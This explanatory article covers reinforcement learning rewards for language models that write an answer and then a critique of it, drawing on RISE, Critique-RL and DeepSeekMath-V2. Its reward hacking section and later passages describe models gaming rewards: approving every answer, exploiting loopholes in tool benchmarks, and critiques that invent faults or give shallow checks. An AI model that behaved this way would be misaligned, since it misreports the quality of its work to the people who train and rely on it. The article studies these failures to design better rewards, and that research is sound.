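# Separate rewards for the answer and the critique in a language model's output

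## How reinforcement learning rewards a generated text

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it after first training the model to predict the next word in a large body of text. The score usually covers the whole output, which makes more sense when the output does one job, such as solving a mathematics problem, than when it does two.

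A model can write an answer and then a critique of that answer. The answer includes the reasoning that leads to the result, and the critique ends in a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". Either part can be good while the other is bad, so a designer has to decide whether to train both with one score or give each its own. The choice matters because of how training algorithms use scores to change the model.

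Suppose a model solves the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 in three steps. It expands the bracket to get 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, subtracts 2x from both sides to get x − 6 = 5, and adds 6 to get x = 11. In some attempts it gets the third step wrong and reaches x = −1. The model then writes one of two critiques, "this solution is correct" or "step 3 is wrong".

### From a score to a change in the model

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each next step in any situation. A complete output sampled during training is a *rollout*, and the *reward* is the number assigned to it.

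The reward for the equation is easy to compute. A short program, the *checker*, compares the final number with 11 and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training openly released models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach, which uses a verification function in place of the model trained on human preferences that earlier methods used. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a reasoning model with such rewards. The model had to put its final result in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could find it. For programming problems, the checker ran the model's code against test cases. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

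Checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. For example, a crude checker might reject "22/2" because the reference answer is "11". Even a faultless checker scores only the part of the text it compares with the reference, so a solution that reaches 11 through two errors that cancel out earns the full point.

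Training then has to convert the reward into new values for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The usual tool is the *policy gradient*. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common estimator as

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $s_t$ for the prompt and the text so far, and $a_t$ for the token drawn at position $t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the log-probability of that token rises fastest. The multiplier $\hat A_t$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, a negative one makes it less likely, and the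 size sets the force of the push.

The probabilities of all possible tokens at a position must sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token, called its logit. When a token with probability $p$ is sampled and has advantage $A$, the gradient raises its logit in proportion to $A(1-p)$ and lowers the logit of each other token in proportion to $A$ times that token's own probability.

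Why subtract a baseline at all? With rewards of 0 and 1, the raw reward would never push any token down, and learning would depend on slow competition between tokens that all get either a push up or nothing. A baseline removes much of that noise and does not bias the result. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set out the short proof: for any quantity $b$ that does not depend on the token about to come up, the average contribution to the gradient is

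$$b\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The same identity turns out to govern what happens to a critique that has no reward of its own.

### Group relative policy optimization

Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes it from other attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt, these earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and rollout $i$ has the advantage

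$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Suppose the model attempts the equation four times and gets x = 11 twice and x = −1 twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1. If only one rollout were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the advantages would be +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Rare successes therefore have a strong effect on training. In a group of sixteen, the size used in *DeepSeek-R1*, a single correct rollout has an advantage of 3.87.

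If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, the training recipes of the later models OLMo 3 and Magistral drop such groups. OLMo 3 also omits the division by $\sigma$. Dividing by $\sigma$ inflates advantages on questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

The complete GRPO objective wraps the advantage in two safeguards. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

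$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \tilde\rho_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the rollout, and $\tilde\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The algorithm adds up these contributions over a rollout, divides by the rollout's length in tokens, $|o_i|$, and averages the results over the group. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that has already become 1.2 times as likely gets no further push from a positive advantage. The last term penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

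GRPO takes its clipping from proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues. PPO gets its baseline from a second network that is trained to estimate, at each token, how much reward is still to come. PPO's advantage can therefore differ between tokens, but it requires training this second network, which is typically about as large as the language model.

### One advantage for every token

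GRPO computes the advantage $A_i$ once per rollout and applies it to every token. In a derivation of 3,000 tokens, "Let" and "=" get as much credit as the step that decides the argument, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) object in *GRAIL* that a flawed step that precedes a correct result gets the same reinforcement as the sound steps around it.

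Uniform credit still works because a filler word turns up in good and bad rollouts alike, so the updates to its probability roughly cancel. But giving some tokens more credit than others seems to work better. Pala and colleagues weighted each token by how sensitive the final answer was to it, and average accuracy over five models rose by about 3.6 points compared with plain GRPO. Liu and colleagues moved credit towards positions where the model's two most likely tokens were close in probability. Their small main model gained 6.55 points on average, but it also wrote answers two to three times longer, and the experiments do not show how much of the gain came from the extra length.

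This matters more when the output includes a critique, because the critique's quality is separate from the answer's. The table shows four rollouts for the equation. The first pair of numbers comes from a reward for the answer alone, and the second from a *summed reward*, which adds another point if the critique's verdict agrees with the checker.

| Rollout | Result | Critique | Answer reward | Advantage | Summed reward | Advantage |
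|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x = 11 | "this solution is correct" | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | x = 11 | "step 3 is wrong" | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | x = −1 | "this solution is correct" | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| D | x = −1 | "step 3 is wrong" | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the answer reward, the false complaint in rollout B gets the same +1 as the correct solution before it, and the accurate complaint in D gets −1. On average, though, this reward does not push the critique in any direction. The reward is fixed once the solution is complete, so the advantage for the critique's tokens does not depend on which critique the model writes, and by the identity above the pushes cancel on average. Suppose that after a correct solution the model writes the favourable verdict with probability 0.8 and the unfavourable one with probability 0.2, and treat each verdict as a single token. Both earn +1. The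 average push on the favourable verdict's logit is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) − 0.2 × 0.8, which is zero.

In practice, some disturbance remains because any finite batch contains noise and GRPO's division by $|o_i|$ weights short critiques slightly differently from long ones. The same parameters also produce both parts of the text, so a change that improves the answer can also make the critique better or worse.

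The summed reward favours accurate critiques, because a true verdict scores higher than a false one whether the solution is correct or wrong. But the total doesn't show which part succeeded. B has a correct solution and a failed critique, D has a wrong solution and a successful critique, and both total 1. The critique also changes the solution's advantage. The solutions in A and B can be identical word for word, yet A's has an advantage of 1.41 and B's has 0 because their critiques differ. More rollouts will average out the part of this difference that is luck, but not the systematic part. A solution gets more credit when its critique tends to be right, so training favours solutions that are easy to judge as well as solutions that are correct. Designers who want to avoid this score the parts separately and use a *mask*, a marker on each token, to apply each score only to its own part.

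Summing rewards is common and often harmless. *DeepSeek-R1* added an accuracy reward and a reward for enclosing the reasoning in the prescribed tags, with equal weight. A missing tag is a simple fault that has little to do with the mathematics, whereas a verdict judges the text with which it shares a reward.

### Earlier rewards for steps and spans

Finer-grained rewards predate this problem. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues and Wu and colleagues gave models more than one score per output by having human annotators judge individual reasoning steps or spans of text. Such labels are expensive and contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a well-known set of step labels, are incorrect. In its experiments, GRPO nevertheless did better with a reward at the end of each step than with a single reward at the end of the output. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024),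 in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, used a language model as the annotator. In their example, a film review praises "breathtaking visuals" and adds that "the story falls flat". The critic's comments are converted into +1 for each word of the praise and −1 for each word of the complaint, in addition to a score for the whole sentence. With this method, 59% of a small model's continuations of negative prompts were positive, compared with 54% with PPO alone. The critic stayed frozen throughout, and its comments received no reward of their own.

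### Reward hacking

Every reward is a stand-in for something harder to measure, and training acts on the stand-in. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which is stricter because it also requires that optimising the stand-in leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a stand-in unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is almost impossible to meet across all possible policies. It holds only if the two rewards rank the policies in the same order or if one of the rewards is constant, and a constant reward provides no signal for training.

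Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain the problem as one of compression. A scoring rule maps many different behaviours to the same number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score alike, and optimisation tends towards whichever is easier to produce. This applies to both checkers and learned scoring models, though not always equally. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them being hacked in large-scale training. But the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of reward hacking with software tools in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained on checker rewards, exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases, against 0.6% for the related DeepSeek-V3. The survey acknowledges that one pair of models is weak evidence about the effect of training.

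In the equation example, the model can earn most of the critique reward without checking its solutions. Suppose it solves nine in ten such equations correctly and earns a point each time its verdict agrees with the checker. If it writes "this solution is correct" every time, it gets 90% of the critique points. If it then gets better at solving equations, its critique score also rises.

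## Deciding whether the critique needs a reward of its own

A designer may prefer not to reward the critique if a model can earn most of that reward by approving every answer. But models rewarded only for their answers still write out checks of their work, and many of those checks find no errors.

### Shallow verification

*Shallow verification*, or superficial self-reflection, is text that looks like a check but has little chance of catching an error. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on answers alone. The model had to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. It arrived at 222, wrote "Let's verify", noted that 222 is even and that its digits add up to 6, and confirmed the result. These facts show only that 222 is a multiple of 6. A multiple of 30 must also end in 0, so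 the correct answer is 2220.

An answer reward does little to discourage empty critiques, since an empty critique written after the final answer earns as much as a careful one. A check in the middle of the reasoning can change the answer and therefore the reward, but it raises the reward only if the first attempt was wrong and the model finds and fixes the error. When the first attempt was right, repeating the same steps earns the same reward as a real check.

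The habit predates reinforcement learning. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found "superficial self-reflection", its name for checks that don't lead to a better solution, in models that had only learned to predict text. In one such model, most passages with phrases like "recheck" occurred in responses that ended in a wrong answer. However, when the study trained a small model, with answer rewards only, to combine three or four given numbers into a target number, the model began to retry more often and succeed more often. The paper concluded that training was turning superficial checks into effective ones. But this task favours that result, because simple arithmetic exposes a failed attempt and a retry can directly lead to a correct answer.

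Results are worse on ordinary mathematics. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models and used another language model to find every point where a candidate answer appeared. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The 90% figure proves little by itself, since a check should leave a right answer unchanged. The scarcity of corrections is stronger evidence that the checks seldom help, because the set included competition problems that the models often got wrong. The models also rechecked easy problems more than hard ones.

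*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise found that the checks the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write after an answer mostly repeat the earlier reasoning. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers alone and saw needless checks overturn correct results. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports that on open-ended tasks, models asked to reflect on a failure repeated the same kind of failure in 85% of 567 attempts.

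These studies describe what models do, but they don't isolate the reward as the cause. Doing so would require comparing training runs that differ only in whether they include a critique reward.

### RISE

Liu, Liang and colleagues made that comparison in May 2025 with a method they call RISE. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available family of models, on 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics. At each step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The checker gave 1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for a missing box.

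The software then picked 128 of the problem-solution pairs and put each into a new prompt with the three scoring rules. The model wrote eight critiques per pair, each of which had to analyse the solution briefly and end with a boxed score. The checker compared the boxed score with the one the solution had received and rewarded the critique on the same scale. PPO updated the model on solutions and critiques together. Because the solution was part of the critique's prompt, the critique's reward trained only the critique's tokens.

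The table gives average accuracy in percent over five sets of mathematics problems. The last column is a baseline, the score for calling every solution incorrect. It is calculated from the RISE models' answer accuracy and assumes that every wrong solution has its result in a box.

| Model size | Answers: answer reward only | Answers: RISE | Verdicts: answer reward only | Verdicts: RISE | Verdicts: always "incorrect" |
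|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

The study's most striking result, the jump from 26.8% to 74.5%, may partly reflect familiarity with the required format. The models trained on answers alone had never seen the verification prompt or its unusual three-valued scale, and the evaluation required an exact match, so a sound judgement in the wrong format counted as an error. The study did not include a control that rewarded a model for writing a well-formed score, whatever its value, which would have shown how much of the gap remained.

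Its numbers limit how much of the gap the format can explain. If most failures were unreadable verdicts, we would not expect verdict accuracy to follow answer accuracy. Yet for the answer-only models the two stay within ten points of each other on every problem set and at every size. The smallest model solved 55.3% of MATH500, a test set drawn from MATH, and judged 54.1% of its solutions correctly. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the figures were 17.4% and 21.0%. A model that writes readable scores and approves nearly everything would produce this pattern. Such approval also fits the studies that Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) cite in *FABSVer*, including DeepSeekMath-V2, in which models trained on answers are overconfident and pass their own faulty work. So most of the gap probably comes from models no longer approving nearly everything.

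A model can stop approving every answer without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. If it usually fails, it can score well by rejecting everything, and on average the 1.5B RISE model scored slightly worse than that. It did distinguish right answers from wrong ones on MATH500, where it solved 54.6% of the problems and its verdicts were right 75.9% of the time. Giving the same verdict every time would have been right at most 54.6% of the time. On Minerva, however, it scored 66.0%, while rejecting everything would have scored 82.8%. The 7B model beat constant rejection by 12 points on average but fell about 17 points short of it on Minerva. The models seem to have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones mainly on problems like those in training.

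In one ablation, a rerun with one thing changed, Liu, Liang and colleagues trained the model to judge solutions written by the finished answer-only model instead of its own current solutions. The prompt, format and amount of data stayed the same. This version solved problems about as well, but its verdicts were significantly less accurate, so something beyond the format must matter. Judging its own current mistakes appears to be part of it. In another ablation, they varied the number of verification prompts from none to as many as there were problems in the batch. As the number increased, verdict accuracy kept rising, while answer accuracy rose, dipped and rose again.

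The benefit to the answers themselves is small, between 0.4 and 1.2 points. The model's verdicts can add a little more when it answers several times and the software takes a vote. With four attempts, weighting the votes by those verdicts gained 1.9 points over a plain majority for the 7B model and 0.2 for the 3B model.

### What the extra rollouts cost

If a model writes $k$ solutions to each of $N$ problems and $m$ critiques of every solution, the number of rollouts grows from $Nk$ to $Nk(1+m)$. The increase is much smaller in RISE, which by default uses 128 verification prompts for 1,024 problems and so adds only an eighth to the rollouts.

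Pan and colleagues, who make this count, avoid the second prompt by having the model write the solution and the critique in one pass. On the same type of processor, their method took 98 hours of computing for the 1.5B model, compared with 192 for RISE, and 244 hours for the 7B model, compared with 384. The single pass can't account for all of that saving, because an eighth more rollouts could hardly have doubled the computing time. Their method also uses GRPO, which doesn't need PPO's second network. After training, their format lets software stop the model at the tag that opens the critique when nobody needs a verdict.

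### A separate critic model

The critique can also come from a different model than the answer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used one model, the actor, to write a solution. A second model, the critic, read the problem and the solution, judged the steps, gave a verdict and suggested changes. The actor then revised its solution using the critique. They kept the actor fixed while training the critic.

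The critic's first reward depended on whether the revised answer was right. Unlike an ordinary answer reward, this one depends on what the critique contains, but it still failed to teach the critic to judge solutions. When every correct revision earned the same reward, the critic became too cautious and the actor tended to leave its own mistakes uncorrected. When repairing a wrong answer earned five times as much as preserving a right one, the critic became too aggressive and the actor changed more correct answers to wrong ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging either correct or incorrect solutions and worse at judging the other kind.

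The approach that worked rewarded the verdict directly in a first stage of training, then added a reward for successful revisions in a second stage while keeping the verdict reward. With a 3B model on MATH, verdict accuracy was 82.8% under the full scheme and 77.7% when the second stage dropped both the verdict reward and the penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. This is good evidence that accurate verdicts need a reward of their own, even when the critique already has some influence on the outcome.

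The 7B actor solved 45.7% of the MATH test problems alone and 58.4% with its critic, using only a solution, a critique and a revision. Conventional reinforcement learning on the actor reached 49.8%, and a majority vote over twelve of its attempts reached 56.8%. SCoRe, an earlier method that trains a single model to correct itself, reached 56.5%, so most of the gain was available without a second model. However, SCoRe's verdicts were right only 72.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the critic's.

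Xi and colleagues acknowledge that a separate critic takes more manual effort and adds complexity. To prepare the models for reinforcement learning, they needed about 22,000 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions for the actor, and 6,000 critiques for the critic. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier project on code, also had to fine-tune its critic on examples first.

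PPO's second network roughly doubles the memory a run needs, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), and training two full language models at once would have a similar effect. Freezing the actor saves some of that memory but requires extra generation, because the actor has to produce a revision for every critique. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a reward that requires two continuations of the task per critique, one with the advice and one without, but its main experiments use a single continuation to save compute.

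A critique model can add only modest time to training. In *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains search agents with a critique model, a training step for a 3B agent took 68.4 seconds without the critique model, 79.5 with a 3B one and 88.9 with a 30B one. A separate critic can also improve the answers of models it never trained with. The 7B critic of Xi and colleagues raised a 72B model's score on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%, a small gain that required no change to the larger model.

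### Training the critique at a different time

A designer who wants one model without mixing rewards can train the two skills in turn. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules of 1,000 steps each in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. The figures are average answer accuracy in percent on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Schedule | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
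|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| 400 steps of critiques, then 600 of answers | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating phases | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternation did best at every size. Starting with critiques helped the two smaller models and made almost no difference to the largest. That order is reasonable because critique training alone produced answers about as good as answer training did, and *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) found that a critic trained by reinforcement learning was also strong at answering.

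Chen and colleagues did not test the reverse order, with answers trained first and critiques last. That order is attractive because RISE's verdicts were worse when the model practised on solutions other than its own current ones. A model that learns to judge first will later make different mistakes, whereas critique training at the end would use the mistakes of the nearly finished model. But this training would also change the parameters that produce the answers, so a designer would have to check whether the answers become less accurate.

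In all of these schedules, each critique phase requires solutions to judge and a checker to label them. Chen and colleagues list the extra sampling and optimisation among their method's limitations.

### Leaving the critique out

Training only the answers, with no critique, takes the least compute. A developer can also cut the shallow checks that models produce without critique training. Kang and colleagues stopped models after they had produced a few plausible candidate answers, which saved 24.5% of the reasoning tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

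A fair comparison should give the answer-only model the compute that the critiques would have used. *V1* (2026) comes close to this. It trained a 4B model on programming problems with eight rollouts per problem. The control used all eight to write solutions, while the other version used four to write solutions and four to judge pairs of solutions. The version that also judged solutions solved more problems at the first attempt on all three code benchmarks, even though it had half as much practice writing them. Both versions used the same number of rollouts, but their compute may have differed slightly because the rollouts were not matched in tokens and a prompt containing two programs is long.

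### When a critique reward is worth its cost

The strongest reason to give the critique its own reward is that someone will act on its verdict where no checker is available, for example by withholding a doubtful answer, sending it to a person or weighting a vote. If unit tests will run on every program anyway, training the model to predict whether they pass adds little. Training the critique still requires a checker, or a grader reliable enough to stand in for one.

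It also helps to test first how well an answer-trained model already judges solutions. Chen and colleagues had models judge another model's solutions. The 1.5B model's verdicts were about 46% accurate after answer training and 62% after critique training. For the 7B model the figures were 68.8% and 69.5%, a gain that would hardly justify the extra training. RISE found a much larger gap at 7B, but its starting model was less prepared, the scoring scale was unfamiliar and the model judged its own solutions. A pilot should therefore use the model's own solutions, allow for differences in format and compare the verdicts' accuracy with that of always approving or always rejecting.

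The model should also succeed and fail often enough for the verdict to be informative. If it solves nearly all problems or nearly none, it can earn almost the full reward by always giving the same verdict. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, which is possible only if both kinds occur.

The case for a separate critique reward is weaker if the goal is only better answers. The gains in mathematics were about one point with RISE and between 0.9 and 2.5 points with alternating phases, so extra answer rollouts are worth trying first. A separate critic makes most sense when the answering model can't be trained further or when one critic must serve several models. Otherwise, RISE's default of one critique for every eight solutions is a starting point that adds little compute.

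## Scoring the answer and the critique

The answer is usually easier to score than the critique, because a checker can often do it. Where no checker exists, as with a proof in ordinary prose, a grader marks the text. A critique is harder to score because it combines a judgement of whether the answer is right with a description of particular faults and sometimes a suggested repair. RISE scored only the judgement. Other schemes score more of the critique, but each leaves out something that a model can then neglect without losing reward.

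### A verdict that matches the checker

The simplest critique reward is 1 if the verdict agrees with the checker and 0 if it doesn't. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses such a reward for a model that follows each reasoning step with a short justification and a label of right or wrong. There were no reference labels for the individual steps, so the critique reward depends only on the model's last label, which covers the final answer. This reward is also meant to discourage bad judgements of earlier steps, since they should tend to make the last label wrong. A separate format reward gives credit for the share of steps with a well-formed critique.

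This leaves the reasons unrewarded. In the equation example, a model that reached x = −1 could criticize the correct first step, miss the error in the third and still earn the full point for the verdict "incorrect".

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that reasons can get worse even when verdicts don't. They studied judges, models that read two responses to a request and pick the better one. The researchers split human experts' explanations of their own choices into single points, then used a language model to count how many of those points each judge also made. The judge made 25% of the experts' points before training, 21% after training on the choice alone, and 37% after training that also rewarded the reasons. During training, the two versions earned almost the same reward for their choices. In the judge trained on choices alone, the share of reasons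 that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

These judges compared other models' responses, so the result may not carry over fully to a model that judges its own work. Agreement with human reasons is also an imperfect measure, because a valid point that the experts didn't list gets no credit. But *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in critiques of single proofs. Leading models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were given 888 proofs that mathematicians had already examined. On average the models rejected 57% of the invalid proofs, but only 45% with an explanation that agreed with the experts' analysis.

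Rewarding a judge's reasons seems to improve its verdicts as well. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge proofs. It caught 67.3% of invalid proofs when the reward covered only the verdict and 72.1% when the reward also covered the reasons. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the gap amounts to fewer than five proofs. Wang and colleagues provide firmer evidence. Their 14-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 82.9% when they added a reward for reasons.

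### A score close to the true one

Proofs don't divide neatly into right and wrong. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used three marks: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a critical gap. They trained a *verifier*, a model that reads a problem and a proof, summarises any faults and ends with a score $s'$. If the experts' mark was $s$, the verifier's reward was

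$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A verifier that gives 0.5 to a perfect proof earns half the reward, and one that gives 0 earns nothing. Partial credit suits graded work better than requiring an exact match, because mistaking a small gap for a fatal one is a lesser error than mistaking a sound proof for a worthless one.

The formula still gives no credit for expressing doubt. Suppose a verifier gives a proof a 60% chance of deserving a score of 1 and a 40% chance of deserving 0. On average, reporting 1 earns 0.6, reporting 0.5 earns 0.5 and reporting 0 earns 0.4. The best report is 1, the same as if the verifier were certain. A later section covers rewards for stated confidence, which can make the model's real confidence the best report.

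Xi and colleagues used a similar rule for summaries of news articles, for which there is no checker. A separate reward model scored each summary, and they rescaled its scores to a range from 1 to 10. The critic also scored the summary, and its reward fell as its score moved further from the reward model's, reaching zero at a fixed distance. Training reduced the critic's average error from 2.77 points to 0.98. This shows closer agreement with the reward model, but not necessarily with a careful reader, because the critic also learns any mistakes the reward model makes.

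### Faults that exist

Both rules depend only on the critique's last line. Shao and colleagues noticed that when a proof is flawed, the verifier can therefore earn the full reward by giving the right score and supporting it with made-up faults. A reader who tried to repair the proof using this critique would look in the wrong place.

To build the verifier's training data, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, favoring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample on the three-mark scale. These marks were enough to train the verifier to score proofs, but they contained no information about whether the faults it named were real.

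To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added *meta-verification*, a check on the critique itself. Experts rated a set of the verifier's critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and judges whether the stated faults exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied its rating, $R_{\text{meta}}$, into the verifier's reward:

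$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The format term is 1 if the output contains both a summary of faults and a readable score, and 0 otherwise. The next table applies the meta-verifier's instructions to several critiques of flawed proofs, assuming each critique is correctly formatted and accurately worded.

| Proof deserves | Critique | Score reward | Meta-verification | Product |
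|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Score 0, all stated faults real | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Score 0, some faults real and some invented | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Score 0, all faults invented | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Score 1, no faults stated | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Score 1, no faults stated | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the two rewards means that a correct score can't make up for invented faults in the critique, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues also multiplied them. When they tried rewarding the reasons alone, their judges began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

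The last two rows show that meta-verification does not penalize missed faults. A critique that reports no faults gets full marks from the meta-verifier even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the score reward penalizes the omission. If the proof deserves 0.5, a critique that misses its error gets the same reward as one that finds the error and invents another. So if the verifier detects that such a proof has a small flaw, but its best guess at the flaw is less than 50% likely to be right, it gets a higher average reward by passing the proof than by naming that guess. The scheme also does not require a complete list of faults, since one real fatal fault is enough to justify a score of 0.

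Kong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving their meta-verifier the experts' own analysis of each proof. The meta-verifier could then lower a critique's score for missing real faults as well as for reporting faults that weren't there. This method requires experts to analyze every training proof in detail, and the project used about 2,000 such annotations.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the DeepSeek verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that rated the critiques had also supplied the reward. The rise shows that training achieved its objective, but it is less certain that experts would have seen the same improvement. A blind comparison by mathematicians would have settled this.

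### One reward for the proof and its critique

Shao and colleagues next trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier to grade them. They also wanted this generator to find faults in its own proofs. Before they trained it to do so, it could repair flaws that someone else pointed out, but it tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

The generator therefore had to write a proof and then a critique of it in the verifier's format. If the verifier gave the proof a score of $s$ and the generator's critique gave it $s'$, the reward for the whole output was

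$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\, s + 0.24\, R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}\big).$$

The table works out the reward for a correctly formatted output whose critique gets a perfect meta-verification score.

| Proof | Score in the critique | From the proof | From the critique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
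| Minor errors | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Failed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof earns more by admitting it than by presenting a flawed proof as correct. The reward also encourages the model to look for faults before finalizing its proof, because fixing one raises the larger part of the reward. A sound proof earns at least 0.76 even if the critique wrongly rejects it, which is more than any flawed proof can earn. With these weights, a model has little to gain from failing deliberately, a problem discussed in a later section.

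This reward is a sum, so the proof and the critique share one advantage. Suppose the generator makes four attempts at a hard problem, all four proofs fail, and only one critique correctly reports the failure. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. With the GRPO formula given earlier, the attempt with the honest critique has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. A single correct solution among four would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight on the critique. The +1.73 also applies to every token of the failed proof. Over many groups, this favours failed proofs whose faults are easy to recognise, as well as honest critiques.

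Shao and colleagues didn't compare this arrangement with a split reward, so their results don't show how much harm it did, if any. The effect should be largest on hard problems, where whole groups fail.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improved, the errors in its proofs became subtler and experts took longer to find them. But the verifier needed new marks on these proofs, since it was most likely to misjudge them. Shao and colleagues automated the marking, relying on the fact that it is easier to check whether a stated fault is real than to find one.

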